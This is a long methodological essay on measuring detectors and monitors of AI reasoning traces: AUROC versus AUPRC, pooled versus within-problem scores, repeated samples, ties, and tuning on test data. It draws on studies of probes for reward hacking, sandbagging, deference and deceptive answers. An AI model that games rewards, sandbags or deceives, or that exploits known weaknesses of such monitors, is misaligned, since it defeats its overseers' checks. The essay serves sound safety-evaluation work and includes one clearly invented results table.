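Fixing an error at the top of a ranking can raise average precision more than fixing one at the bottom, even when both raise the AUROC equally. Suppose four traces, ranked from highest score to lowest, are negative, positive, negative, positive. The AUROC is 0.25 and average precision is 0.50. Swapping either the top two traces or the bottom two raises the AUROC to 0.50, but average precision rises to 0.75 with the top swap and only to 0.58 with the bottom one.

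On this view, the choice between AUROC and AUPRC depends on which errors matter, not on how rare the positives are. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when false positives are expensive and only the top of the list will get attention, as in choosing molecules for costly laboratory tests. They recommend AUROC when missed cases do serious harm and the threshold will be low, as in early cancer screening. A safety detector can fit either description. If reviewers can read only the top 100 of 100,000 traces, errors further down the list don't affect what they read. If they can read 10,000, the detector works more like a screening test.

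They also warn that AUPRC can favour groups in which positives are common. In a simulation of two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%, selecting for AUPRC mostly improved the ranking within the 5% group, and in the more realistic version it worsened the ranking within the 1% group. On four real datasets, the bias grew with the difference in base rates between groups, though results were mixed where the rates were similar. The proof assumes that scores are calibrated in the group with fewer positives and that its base rate approaches zero. A developer who uses AUPRC to select a deference detector may improve it on medical questions, where deference is common, and neglect subjects where deference is rare.

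The older advice to prefer AUPRC under class imbalance spread partly through careless citation. McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers that claimed AUPRC was better in this setting. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it. The most frequently cited paper recommends looking at the precision-recall curve, not ranking models by the area under it.

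Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, likewise used simulations and a real case to argue that the preference for precision-recall curves rests on a misinterpretation. Van Calster and colleagues add that AUPRC mixes ranking quality with the base rate and has no clear interpretation. These objections are convincing for comparing models on a single dataset, where the base rate is the same for all of them, but they don't help a developer who needs to know how many alarms will be false.

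AUPRC doesn't measure precision in use either if the test set's base rate differs from the one in deployment. Most of the testbed's test sets are about half positive, so average precision on them would look far better than precision in use. A developer should calculate precision from the TPR, the FPR and the base rate expected in deployment.

*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both AUROC and AUPRC for applications that must limit the share of alarms that are false. AUROC does not account for that share. AUPRC is based on the lowest share at each level of recall, but the developer needs the highest recall at each tolerable share. The paper proposes using the area under a curve that plots this recall against the share. A developer with a single limit can report the TPR at that limit, for example when no more than half of the alarms are false.

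When the developer can say how many false alarms they would accept to catch one true case, Van Calster and colleagues recommend net benefit, which divides the number of false alarms by that limit and subtracts the result from the number of true cases caught. If the limit is 19, the detector that catches 80 true cases and raises 999 false alarms in 100,000 traces has a net benefit of 80 − 999/19, or about 27 true cases. If the limit is nine, the net benefit is 80 − 999/9 = −31, and the developer would do better to switch the detector off.

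## Pooled scores, repeated samples and the unit that matters

The measures so far treat every trace as a separate case. But datasets of reasoning traces usually contain many samples of each problem, so a thousand traces may come from only 20 problems. This repetition changes what AUROC measures and how precise the estimate is.

### Telling problems apart and telling traces apart

Suppose a test set has ten traces of problem A, nine of them positive, and ten traces of problem B, one of them positive. A detector gives every trace of A a score of 0.8 and every trace of B a score of 0.2. All scores within a problem are tied, so the AUROC for each problem is 0.5. Pooling the 20 traces gives 10 positives and 10 negatives, which form 100 pairs. In 81 pairs, a positive from A scores above a negative from B. In 18 pairs, both traces come from the same problem and tie; each tie counts as half, which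 adds 9. In the last pair, the positive from B scores below the negative from A. The pooled AUROC is therefore 90/100, or 0.90.

This detector recognises the problem on which the property is common and can't tell two traces of one problem apart. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, use a similar example and write the pooled value as a weighted average:

pooled AUROC = (N_same · A_same + N_diff · A_diff) / (N_same + N_diff).

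Here N_same is the number of positive–negative pairs from the same problem, and A_same is the share of them that the detector ranks correctly, with ties counting one half. N_diff and A_diff are the same quantities for pairs from different problems. If every one of K problems has the same number of positives as the others, and the same number of negatives as the others, 1/K of the pairs come from the same problem. With 50 problems, raising A_same from 0.5 to 1 without changing A_diff would raise the pooled AUROC by only 0.01.

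Zhou and colleagues tested whether a model's certainty predicts a correct answer, using five reasoning models and three sets of mathematics and science questions. One of their measures was the gap in log-probability between the most likely next token and the twentieth most likely, averaged over the trace. When answers were pooled, an average of 99% of the pairs of right and wrong answers came from different questions. The measure's AUROC was 0.799 pooled and 0.583 over same-question pairs. For Gemma 4 26B, the figures were 0.763 and 0.498, so the measure was no better than chance at telling that model's right answers to a question from its wrong ones.

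A detector can score a positive from one problem above a negative from another because the positive's problem has more positives, or because the trace itself shows the property. A high A_diff therefore doesn't prove that the detector only recognises problems. Only comparing positives and negatives from the same problem rules out the first explanation.

### Correct programs in a new language

Campos and colleagues found a similar gap with probes that predicted whether a model's programs were correct. When they applied them to a new programming language, the pooled AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.81, depending on the model and method. Over pairs of programs for the same problem, it was between 0.58 and 0.64.

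They also trained one probe on the model's activations before it had written any code for each program, and another on its activations at the last token of the code. The first probe has no information about the program.

| Model and point of reading | Training language, pooled | Training language, within-problem | New language, pooled | New language, within-problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, before any code | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.755 | 0.531 |
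| Qwen3-Coder, last token of code | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.795 | 0.627 |
| gpt-oss, before any code | 0.720 | 0.524 | 0.669 | 0.478 |
| gpt-oss, last token of code | 0.864 | 0.781 | 0.673 | 0.623 |

For Qwen3-Coder in the training language, the probe that read the finished program had a within-problem AUROC 0.106 higher than the probe that did not, but a pooled AUROC only 0.004 higher. A reader could not tell from the pooled figures alone that one of the probes had never seen a program. For gpt-oss, access to the program changed the pooled AUROC a lot in the training language but hardly at all in a new one, where the within-problem AUROC still rose by 0.145.

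The prompt-only probe should give every program for a problem the same score, so its within-problem AUROC should be exactly 0.5. Its values in the table range from 0.478 to 0.531, perhaps because tiny numerical differences break the ties. Gaps of 0.03 between within-problem results in this study may therefore mean little.

Pooling can also change which method looks best. On Qwen3-Coder in new languages, the simplest predictor of correctness was the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether the program was right. Of five methods, it had the lowest pooled AUROC (0.755) but the highest within-problem AUROC (0.629). A developer choosing among several programs for one problem would have had no reason to prefer the method with the highest pooled AUROC (0.810).

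### Good rankings that pooling hides

Pooling can also understate how well a detector separates positives from negatives within each dataset. Suppose a detector scores positives at 0.3 and negatives at 0.1 in one dataset, and positives at 0.8 and negatives at 0.6 in another. Its AUROC is 1 on each. If the datasets are the same size and half of each is positive, a quarter of the pooled pairs match a positive at 0.3 with a negative at 0.6. The detector ranks those pairs wrongly and the rest correctly, so the pooled AUROC is 0.75.

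Different base rates make this worse. If nine in ten traces are positive in the first dataset and one in ten in the second, the wrongly ranked pairs make up 81% of the total and the pooled AUROC falls to 0.19. A researcher who saw only that number might conclude that the detector had learned to score negative traces above positive ones.

An AUROC of 1 is the better description if the developer can set a separate threshold for each dataset, because the results will then be perfect. If the developer must use a single threshold, 0.75 is better, because any threshold low enough to catch the positives at 0.3 will also flag the negatives at 0.6.

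The same effect appears in a milder form across problems. Suppose positives score one standard deviation above negatives within every problem, which gives a within-problem AUROC of 0.76. If average scores also vary between problems with the same standard deviation, and this variation is unrelated to the label, the AUROC over pairs from different problems is Φ(1/2), or 0.69. A detector's pooled AUROC can therefore fall because some prompts get higher scores than others, even on the tasks where Ivanova and colleagues balance the classes within each prompt, such as termination.

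*Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) compares the problem to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. It reports pooled results only for completeness. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), reports both the pooled AUROC and an average that weights each data source equally for each detector. It warns that a detector can get a high pooled score by separating easy positives in one source from easy negatives in another.

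Averages across datasets give a test set of 50 traces as much influence as one of 5,000, and opposite results can cancel out, so the separate values should be reported beside the average. The number of datasets is also usually small. Ivanova and colleagues average g-mean² over their seven main tasks and caution that seven is a small number.

### Averaging over problems

*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) defines a within-problem score that excludes comparisons between problems. The score is the average of the AUROCs calculated separately over each problem's correct and wrong traces, with every problem weighted equally.

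The detector cuts a trace three-quarters of the way through, lets the model continue from there, and checks whether it reaches the same answer. Each trace therefore gets one of two scores, and the AUROC for a problem is (1 + r_C − r_W)/2, where r_C is the share of correct traces that reach the same answer again and r_W is the share of wrong traces that do. For gpt-oss-20b on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, r_C averaged 87.8% and r_W averaged 42.6%, which gives an AUROC of 0.726. The method had the highest average AUROC in 15 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

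The definition excludes every problem whose traces are all correct or all wrong, because such a problem has no pair of correct and wrong traces to compare. For gpt-oss-120b on a set of 100 science problems, 73 remained. Zhou and colleagues, who use the same kind of average, kept 865 of 1,290 combinations of model and question. The result describes only problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and which problems these are depends on the model and the number of samples. If a model solves a problem 99% of the time, ten samples will all be correct in about 90% of cases, and 128 samples in about 28%.

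Weighting problems equally gives lopsided ones a lot of influence. Suppose each problem has 128 traces and the detector ranks them at random. A problem with 64 correct and 64 wrong traces has 4,096 pairs, and its AUROC has a standard error of 0.05. A problem with 127 correct and one wrong has 127 pairs and a standard error of 0.29, because its AUROC depends entirely on where the one wrong trace ranks. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) instead weights each pair equally, which gives the first problem 32 times the weight of the second.

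The choice of weights can change the conclusion. On Gemma 4 26B, the certainty measure that scored 0.498 with equal weight per pair scores 0.568 with equal weight per question. Researchers who report a "within-problem AUROC" should therefore state which weights they used and how many problems they kept.

### Which score answers which question

If a developer wants to select the best of several traces for one question, or to weight their votes, only the within-question score is relevant. Taubenfeld and colleagues weighted votes among sampled answers by the model's confidence in each, which they measured in four ways. The method with the highest within-question score, 62.3%, reduced the number of samples needed by 46%. The method with the lowest, 52.2%, reduced it by only 10%, even though it had the smallest calibration error of the four. A model that gave 95% confidence to every answer on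 easy questions and 5% to every answer on hard ones could be perfectly calibrated and still not help choose between two answers to the same question.

Deciding which problems need a stronger model or a human reviewer depends on the ability to rank problems. Zhou and colleagues measure this ability directly, as the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher success rate also has the higher average certainty. This probability was 0.740 for the certainty measure based on the gap in log-probability. It fell to 0.666 on questions the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, so part of the advantage came from questions the model always or never solved.

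They then used both abilities in one system. Certainty early in a trace determined how many responses to sample for the question, and certainty near the end weighted the votes. The system reached 79.54% accuracy, compared with 78.71% for a majority vote over 256 responses, and generated only 17.6% as many tokens. The reduction in tokens came from adjusting the number of responses, while the benefit of weighting the votes depended on the model.

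A pooled AUROC is appropriate for a safety monitor that applies one threshold to all incoming traces, if the test set has the same mix of prompts as the traffic. But a pooled AUROC doesn't show whether the detector found evidence of the property in the reasoning or recognised the kind of prompt on which the property is common. Telling these apart requires comparing pairs of traces from the same prompt. *hacktrace* (2026), which detects reward hacking in code generation, reports a within-problem AUROC.

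The professor's-hint task of Ivanova and colleagues has no within-question AUROC, because each question's labelled traces all belong to one class. Every positive-negative pair in the pooled AUROC therefore comes from two different questions. The user-opinion task has the same design. A researcher could use traces written without the hint as negatives for the same question, but a detector could then separate the classes just by detecting whether a trace mentions a professor.

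### Why a thousand rollouts can be a small sample

Rollouts of one prompt share its subject, its vocabulary and its difficulty, so their scores tend to be alike. A second rollout adds less information than a trace of a new problem would. If a test set has n traces, with m per problem, and the scores of two traces of one problem have a correlation of ρ within their class, the effective sample size is roughly

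n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The out-of-distribution set for the hint task has 1,196 rollouts from 20 questions, or about 60 per question. If scores within a question have a correlation of 0.1, the rollouts carry as much information as about 174 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the equivalent number is about 39, and if all rollouts of a question get the same score, it is 20. The usual formula for the standard error of AUROC under chance treats the 704 positives and 492 negatives as independent and gives 0.017. With 20 independent rollouts, ten in each class, it would give 0.13.

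Balanced prompts reduce this problem, because a prompt that raises the scores of all its traces raises positives and negatives alike. But a detector may still work better on some prompts than on others. On the out-of-distribution set for atypical answers, the standard error of 0.022 assumes independent traces, but the traces come from only 22 questions. If the per-question AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the average would be 0.2/√22, or about 0.043, and more rollouts of the same questions wouldn't reduce it.

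The usual remedy is a clustered bootstrap, which resamples whole problems. From a test set of 20 problems, the researcher draws 20 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. All of a problem's traces are included each time it is drawn. The researcher calculates the AUROC on this new set, repeats the procedure a thousand times or more, and uses the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. To compare two detectors, the researcher calculates both AUROCs on each resampled set and builds the interval from the differences between them.

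Campos and colleagues resample the test problems 2,000 times. Because their Python, C++ and Java sets contain the same problems, they use the same draw of problems for every pair of languages. They also add the variation between three splits of the data, since resampling the test problems doesn't capture the effect of training on different problems.

When Iwase and colleagues modelled how often answers came back after a cut, they found that standard errors treating each continuation as independent were two to four times too small. The effective sample size was therefore between a quarter and a sixteenth of the number of continuations.

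Sampling uncertainty is noticeable even with many questions. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a within-question AUROC of 0.650 for a probe for correct answers, measured on 1,019 questions with ten samples each. Resampling the questions gave a 95% interval of 0.631 to 0.669. With 20 such questions, the interval would be about seven times as wide, from 0.51 to 0.79. More samples per question would narrow it somewhat, but only more questions can reduce the uncertainty that comes from differences between questions. A bootstrap on 20 questions also tends to give intervals that are too narrow, because so few questions represent the full range poorly.

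### False alarms per task

Repeated samples also affect how many tasks reviewers have to check. An AI agent may attempt a task several times, or a monitor may check it at several steps, and a reviewer has to look at the task if any attempt or step raises an alarm. If a detector has n independent chances to raise a false alarm on a harmless task, each with probability p, it raises at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Gao calculates this for a 5% FPR.

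| Chances per task | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a false alarm | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

False alarms on attempts at the same task are rarely independent, since the attempts resemble each other. With ten attempts per task, a 5% FPR per trace could mean that reviewers see anywhere from 5% of harmless tasks, if all attempts at a task always get the same verdict, to 50%, if no task ever gets more than one false alarm. Testing more traces doesn't narrow this range unless the researcher records which task each trace belongs to.

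To keep the FPR per task at 5% when each task has ten independent attempts, a developer would have to cut the FPR per trace to about 0.5%. More directly, the developer can take the highest score among each task's harmless traces and set the threshold on those maxima, as Gao does. This works whatever the correlation between attempts, but each task counts as one case, so a hundred tasks with ten attempts each provide only 100 negatives for certifying a threshold, not 1,000. In Gao's test on an agent that used business software, 173 completed runs produced 2,237 scored steps, but the test set had only 28 independent negative cases.

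Repeated chances also make detection more likely. A detector with a TPR of 30% per trace would catch 66% of tasks that contain three independent positive traces. The number of attempts in a test should therefore match the deployed system. When Gao varied the number of attempts per task between one and ten, the results changed sharply. Even the ten-attempt version doesn't describe a system that halts at the first alarm, because that system would never make the later attempts.

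## Errors in computing, comparing and describing the score

A researcher can publish a misleading AUROC even after collecting suitable traces, labeling them well and grouping them by problem. Errors made after the experiment are often the easiest to fix, provided the researcher kept the raw score of every trace.

### Verdicts, ties and missing scores

If a detector returns only yes or no, every trace has one of two scores. A positive scores above a negative when the detector flags the positive and passes the negative, which happens in a share TPR × TNR of pairs. The pair ties when the detector flags both traces or passes both. With ties counting one half,

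AUROC = TPR · TNR + ½ [TPR(1 − TNR) + (1 − TPR)TNR] = (TPR + TNR)/2.

An AUROC computed from binary verdicts equals balanced accuracy. It is a valid AUROC, but it describes a single threshold, so it is usually lower than the AUROC of the graded scores behind the verdicts. If the graded scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes and have an AUROC of 0.92, verdicts from the best threshold have an AUROC of 0.84. Verdicts from a threshold two standard deviations below the best one have an AUROC of 0.58.

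Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, measured this loss on three open-weight models that judged their own answers to mathematics problems. For each answer, they recorded the model's verdict and the probability it gave to "YES". With Qwen2.5-7B on grade-school problems, the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.582 using the verdicts and 0.873 using the probabilities. A probe on the same model's activations scored 0.858. The probe would appear to lead by 0.28 against the verdicts, but it trails the probabilities by a statistically insignificant 0.015. Across six combinations of model and dataset, using verdicts instead of probabilities lowered the judge's AUROC by 0.15 to 0.29.

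An AUROC can be calculated for a yes-or-no monitor, though Ivanova and colleagues write that such monitors have none and therefore leave theirs out of the AUROC results. On the termination task, where half the cases are positive, a monitor that flags 97% of cases has an AUROC of at most 0.53, and one that flags everything has exactly 0.5. Leaving them out was still sensible, since those figures would look comparable with AUROCs from graded scores.

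Some papers report more than one kind of AUROC. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) tests whether models were trained on particular books. For one comparison, it reports an AUROC of 0.79 from binary predictions, 0.81 for whole books and 0.64 for single paragraphs. The last two are averages over class-balanced subsets. The paper labels each variant, but anyone quoting an AUROC from it needs to specify which one.

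Confidence scores from 0 to 100 can be almost as coarse as verdicts. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) analysed the confidence scores that 33 models gave for their answers to up to 1,500 exam questions each. The median model gave a score of 90 or more on 91% of questions. Gemma 3 1B gave exactly 100 on 96% of questions, and its AUROC for correct answers was 0.498. If half of its answers had been wrong and every score below 100 had been for a wrong answer, its AUROC would have been only 0.54.

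If a share t of pairs tie and the detector ranks a share w of the others correctly, AUROC is t/2 + (1 − t)w. A monitor that ties on half of all pairs and ranks 90% of the rest correctly has an AUROC of 0.70. Asking it for finer scores might raise that figure, but the extra digits may not carry any information.

In Gulati and Wunder's data, between 68% and 96% of the token probabilities were within 0.02 of 0 or 1, yet no single value accounted for more than 5% of them. A script that rounds saved scores to two decimals would merge most of them into a few values. Researchers should save scores at full precision and use a function that counts ties as one half. A custom function that sorts traces by score and leaves tied ones in file order can give an AUROC of 1 to a detector that gives every trace the same score, if the positives come first in the file.

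Missing scores can do more damage than ties. In Cacioli's study, DeepSeek-R1 declined to answer 71 of 72 free-text questions, but the software recorded the refusals as confident answers and marked them wrong. The first version of the study therefore reported that the model was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, by a margin corresponding to an AUROC of about 0.07. Cacioli found the mistake and withdrew the result. In another dataset, the software filled in a confidence of 50 for 980 of one model's 1,500 answers because it could not find a number in the output. The fix is to store missing scores as missing, report how many there are, and keep the raw responses so that others can check.

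### Choosing settings on the test set

Trying several settings and reporting the highest test AUROC tends to overstate a detector's performance, because the best score is partly luck. The setting might be a probe's layer, a classifier's regularisation strength (which limits how large its weights can grow), or an LLM monitor's prompt. With 29 positives and 29 negatives, about the size of the termination test set, the AUROC of a useless detector has a standard error of 0.076. The best of 40 independent, useless detectors has an expected AUROC of about 0.66, a little over two standard errors above 0.5.

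| Useless detectors tried | Expected best AUROC, 29 traces per class | Expected best AUROC, 300 traces per class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| 40 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

Neighbouring layers of one model give similar scores, so 40 layers amount to fewer than 40 independent attempts. The inflation from choosing a layer on test data varies widely between studies. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found that, for probes on models of brain recordings, choosing the layer on validation data instead lowered the reported peak by an average of 0.034 over 36 comparisons, and by as much as 0.191. In nine of the 36, it also reversed a finding that an intermediate layer beat the model's output. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found that picking the best of twelve layers on test data raised accuracy by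 only 0.001 to 0.019.

Choosing the best random seed usually matters less. The AUROC of Gulati and Wunder's probes had a standard deviation of 0.003 to 0.014 across seeds, so reporting the best of five would raise it by roughly 0.003 to 0.016. Gulati and Wunder instead averaged the outputs of five seeds.

The usual fix is to choose every setting on data outside the test set, then run the test once. Ivanova and colleagues tried 50 configurations of each probe and picked the one with the highest g-mean² on validation data. Bajwa and Poesio chose among 32 layers by cross-validation on the training data. They used one simple type of probe to choose the layer for all five types, and acknowledge that this slightly favours the type they used. *VERA* (2026), a study of language models as judges, chose layers on a separate validation split. It also states which score was used to calculate any AUROC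 that doesn't come from its own method.

Validation scores can't show which regularisation strength is best when every setting scores about 1. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports this problem with 100 training examples per class. Taking the first of the tied settings would have selected the strongest regularisation, which reduced the trained probe to little more than the difference between the two class averages. In a related test with 2,000 examples, a difference-of-averages direction scored 0.741 and a trained direction scored 0.806. The researchers broke ties by log-loss and applied the same rule to the probes, the TF-IDF classifier and the embedding classifier.

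### Tuning on the new data

If labels from the new data have influenced the detector, the result is no longer a pure test of transfer. Using those labels to choose a new threshold can raise g-mean² but doesn't change AUROC, while using them to choose a layer, a set of features or a prompt can raise both.

Yoo and Skapars raised their probe's score from 0.606 to 0.832 by using labelled sandbagging examples, and they report the two results separately. If they had published only the second, as an out-of-distribution score, a developer without such labels would have expected the probe to perform far better than it would.

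Rewriting a monitor's prompt after looking at its mistakes is also tuning, even though no weights change. Ivanova and colleagues tried several prompts to stop their monitors from predicting termination too often. The monitors still did badly, so any selection effect can't explain the main result, but the same process could inflate the score of a monitor that did well.

A summary can also include results that used target labels. Moustafa and colleagues trained a probe on half of each test dataset and clearly labelled it an "upper-bound" probe. Their table's overall average of 0.51 includes it, while the six probes that had no labels from the test datasets average 0.44. Someone who read only the overall average would conclude that the probes were at chance, but on balance those six ranked honest responses as more deceptive than lies.

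Clearer descriptions would mostly fix this. A report can say that a detector used no labels from the new data, or that it used 200 of them to choose a layer or to train. Labels used for choosing or training must not come from the test traces. The report should also say what changed between training and test. Gulati and Wunder moved a probe from one mathematics dataset to another, but the numerical precision of the model's weights and the limit on answer length also changed, so they call it a joint shift and don't attribute the drop in performance to the dataset alone.

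### Unequal comparisons

Two detectors' AUROCs may accidentally be computed on different traces. An LLM monitor may refuse some requests or return text that the software can't parse, and the traces left without a score may be the hardest. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.80 but ranks a fifth of the positives no better than chance, dropping those positives raises its AUROC to 0.875.

*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) reports enough detail to check whether missing scores explain a difference in AUROC. For one model, a score based on token likelihood had an AUROC of 0.754 with 33 deceptive responses, while a score based on the model's stated belief had an AUROC of 0.600 with 27. The counts differ because some responses lacked the second score. Suppose the 27 are among the 33 and the honest responses are about the same for both scores. Even if the token score ranked the six extra responses perfectly,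 its AUROC on the other 27 would be about 0.70. The missing responses therefore don't explain the whole gap, although the two confidence intervals overlap slightly with so few cases.

The simplest fix is to compare detectors only on traces that all of them scored, and to report how many each one missed. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) applied the same principle to models, keeping a question only if all three models' responses passed its checks. This makes the comparison fair, but the results apply only to the questions that were kept.

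Unequal training is harder to correct. When Gulati and Wunder trained probes on thousands of labelled answers from the target dataset, the probes beat the judge's probability in five of six comparisons, by 0.030 to 0.169. When they trained the probes on the other dataset, the judge won five of six, by 0.014 to 0.100. Which method usually won therefore depended on whether the probes were trained on labels from the target dataset. Gulati and Wunder point out that a fairer test of the probes would train a classifier on the same labels, using the judge's probability and other features of its output.

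A comparison can also attribute a difference in scores to the wrong cause. The eight published probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested are all linear and differ mainly in their training data, so the researchers present their results as a comparison of training data more than of probe designs.

### Comparing scores across tasks

*PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting when language models will succeed, describes AUROC as suitable for comparing scenarios with different ratios of positives to negatives. That is correct if only the ratio differs, but the mix of easy and hard cases usually differs too.

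Two AUROCs may also rank different things, such as single traces and whole audits. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) tests an auditing tool in which one language model converses with another and a judge grades the conversations. The tool reached AUROCs between 0.89 and 1.00 when comparing ordinary models with versions whose tendency to refuse harmful requests had been removed. But each score summarises a whole audit of eight scenarios, with ten audits of each version. If scores for a single scenario had an AUROC of only 0.76, averaging eight independent scenarios would raise it to 0.98. The result is good evidence that the tool separates the two versions of a model, but it doesn't show that the tool is more accurate than a detector with an AUROC of 0.76 on single traces.

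Comparisons across tasks are safer when they use a common reference. A researcher can report how much a detector improves on the same simple baseline for each task, or how close it comes to a detector trained on that task's own data. Even these differences aren't strictly comparable, because a gain from 0.95 to 0.98 may be harder than one from 0.60 to 0.63.

### What 0.8 does not mean

An AUROC of 0.8 means that, barring ties, a detector scores the positive trace higher in 80% of pairs of one positive and one negative trace. People often take it to mean that the detector is right about 80% of traces, but a detector in use classifies one trace at a time. Common descriptions encourage this mistake. For example, *Blood proteomics for quantitative biomarkers of cellular therapies*, a biomedical review, describes AUROC as a summary of a test's "overall accuracy".

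An AUROC of 0.8 does not generally mean 80% accuracy. On a test set that is half positive, a detector with that AUROC can reach at most 72% accuracy if its scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes. With other distributions it can reach up to 90%, and with a threshold so low that it flags everything, its accuracy is 50%. When one trace in a hundred is positive, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate but has an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC of 0.8 does mean 80% accuracy when the detector gives only yes-or-no verdicts and the classes are equal in size.

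Reporting other measures next to AUROC causes confusion when their chance levels differ. A detector with an AUROC of 0.69 and normally distributed scores with equal spread in both classes has, at its best threshold, an accuracy of 64% on a balanced set and a g-mean² of 0.41. Someone who applied AUROC's chance level of 0.5 to all three would conclude that the g-mean² was worse than random, although random flagging gives at most 0.25. The caption of Ivanova and colleagues' summary plot of AUROCs mistakenly defines the shaded below-chance region as g-mean² under 0.25, apparently carried over from the plot before it. A reader who applied that limit to AUROC would count 0.40 as better than chance.

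Comparing g-mean² with AUROC is a quick way to check for mix-ups of this kind. If a detector flags the positive and passes the negative in a pair, it ranks that pair correctly, so ordinary g-mean² can never exceed AUROC on the same traces. If a table shows a higher g-mean², the two numbers come from different traces, someone has made a mistake, or the g-mean² uses the adjusted TPR of Guan and colleagues, as it does for the professor's-hint task.

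A mean over several test sets may not describe the results on any of them. In Moustafa and colleagues' study, logistic regression averaged 0.47 over four kinds of lie and two depths in the model, which suggests a useless probe, but the individual values ranged from 0.13 to 0.84. Choosing the better depth for each kind of lie would raise the average to about 0.55, but that choice requires labels. Moustafa and colleagues report all eight values, so readers can see that the probe works on one kind of lie and reverses on another.

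The method of averaging also affects the score. Bajwa and Poesio's best pooled score for deception, 0.722, mostly reflects the larger and harder of the two new datasets. A simple mean of that probe's two scores would be at least 0.82. Gautam and colleagues report the rate of critical failures separately from the average safety score because a high average can hide them. The equivalent for detectors is to report the AUROC for every test set and highlight the lowest.

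### One results table, read badly and then properly

The following results are invented. Researchers trained a TF-IDF classifier on 4,000 labelled traces about moral dilemmas to detect deference to a professor's hint. They chose its settings and threshold using other dilemmas, and used labels from the two new topics only for testing. An LLM monitor, given no examples, produced yes-or-no verdicts on the same traces and flagged about a fifth of the negatives on every topic. A third classifier, trained on the same dilemmas, received only the question. All traces for a given question belong to the same class, and the 95% intervals come from resampling questions.

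| | Moral dilemmas | Physical tasks | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces per class | 600 | 500 | 400 |
| Questions | 120 | 100 | 80 |
| TF-IDF AUROC | 0.90 (0.86–0.94) | 0.74 (0.66–0.82) | 0.36 (0.27–0.45) |
| Question-only AUROC | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Monitor AUROC | 0.71 (0.65–0.77) | 0.70 (0.63–0.77) | 0.69 (0.61–0.77) |
| TF-IDF g-mean² | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| TF-IDF TPR at 1% FPR | 24% | 8% | 0% |

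This example misreads the scores: "The TF-IDF classifier recognises deference with 90% accuracy, clearly better than the monitor's 71%. It averages 0.55 on new topics, so traces about those topics contain almost no sign of deference. Its g-mean² is 0.21, so it is worse than guessing on physical tasks."

The AUROC of 0.90 on dilemmas is weak evidence that the classifier detects deference, because a classifier without access to the reasoning reaches 0.85. Most of the ranking could come from recognising dilemmas on which the model is easily swayed. The 0.74 on physical tasks is more informative. The question alone predicts almost nothing there and the interval excludes 0.5, so the words of the trace probably carry some signal that transfers. The low g-mean² on those tasks suggests that the old threshold is badly placed for them, since a well-placed one would give about 0.46 if the scores were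 normal with equal spread. A new threshold still wouldn't make the classifier good at flagging rare cases, because it catches only 8% of deferring traces at a 1% FPR.

On medical questions the ranking is reversed, and so is the question-only classifier's. A plausible explanation is that topics associated with deference in the dilemmas are associated with independence here. Training a classifier on some of the medical traces and testing it on other questions would show whether the traces contain a usable signal. The average of 0.55 hides both the partial success and the reversal.

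The monitor is the better choice for medical questions. On physical tasks the two intervals overlap widely, so the researchers would need an interval for the difference in AUROC to say which detector ranks traces better. The monitor's AUROCs come from binary verdicts, and using its graded confidence instead might give an AUROC above 0.70. With verdicts alone, it flags a fifth of all negatives and can't be set to a stricter threshold. These results don't show that monitors are better or worse than TF-IDF classifiers in general, because only the classifier had training examples.

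For readers to reach these conclusions, a report must contain:

- the definition of a positive and a negative, the way the researchers assigned labels, and the number of traces and separate problems in each class of each test set
- the score behind each AUROC (verdict, stated confidence, token probability or classifier output), the treatment of ties, and the number of missing scores
- the data that determined each setting and threshold, and the number of settings tried
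- the differences between training and test data, and any use of labels from the new data
- a separate AUROC for every test set, with an interval that respects repeated samples, and a statement of whether it is pooled or within-problem
- results for all detectors on the same traces, with the labelled examples each one received
- at least one baseline that has no access to the reasoning
- the TPR at an FPR that a user could tolerate, and the TPR and FPR at the threshold fixed in advance
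- the chance level of every measure, calculated for that task if the measure has an adjustment
- the raw scores and labels, so that others can recompute all of the above
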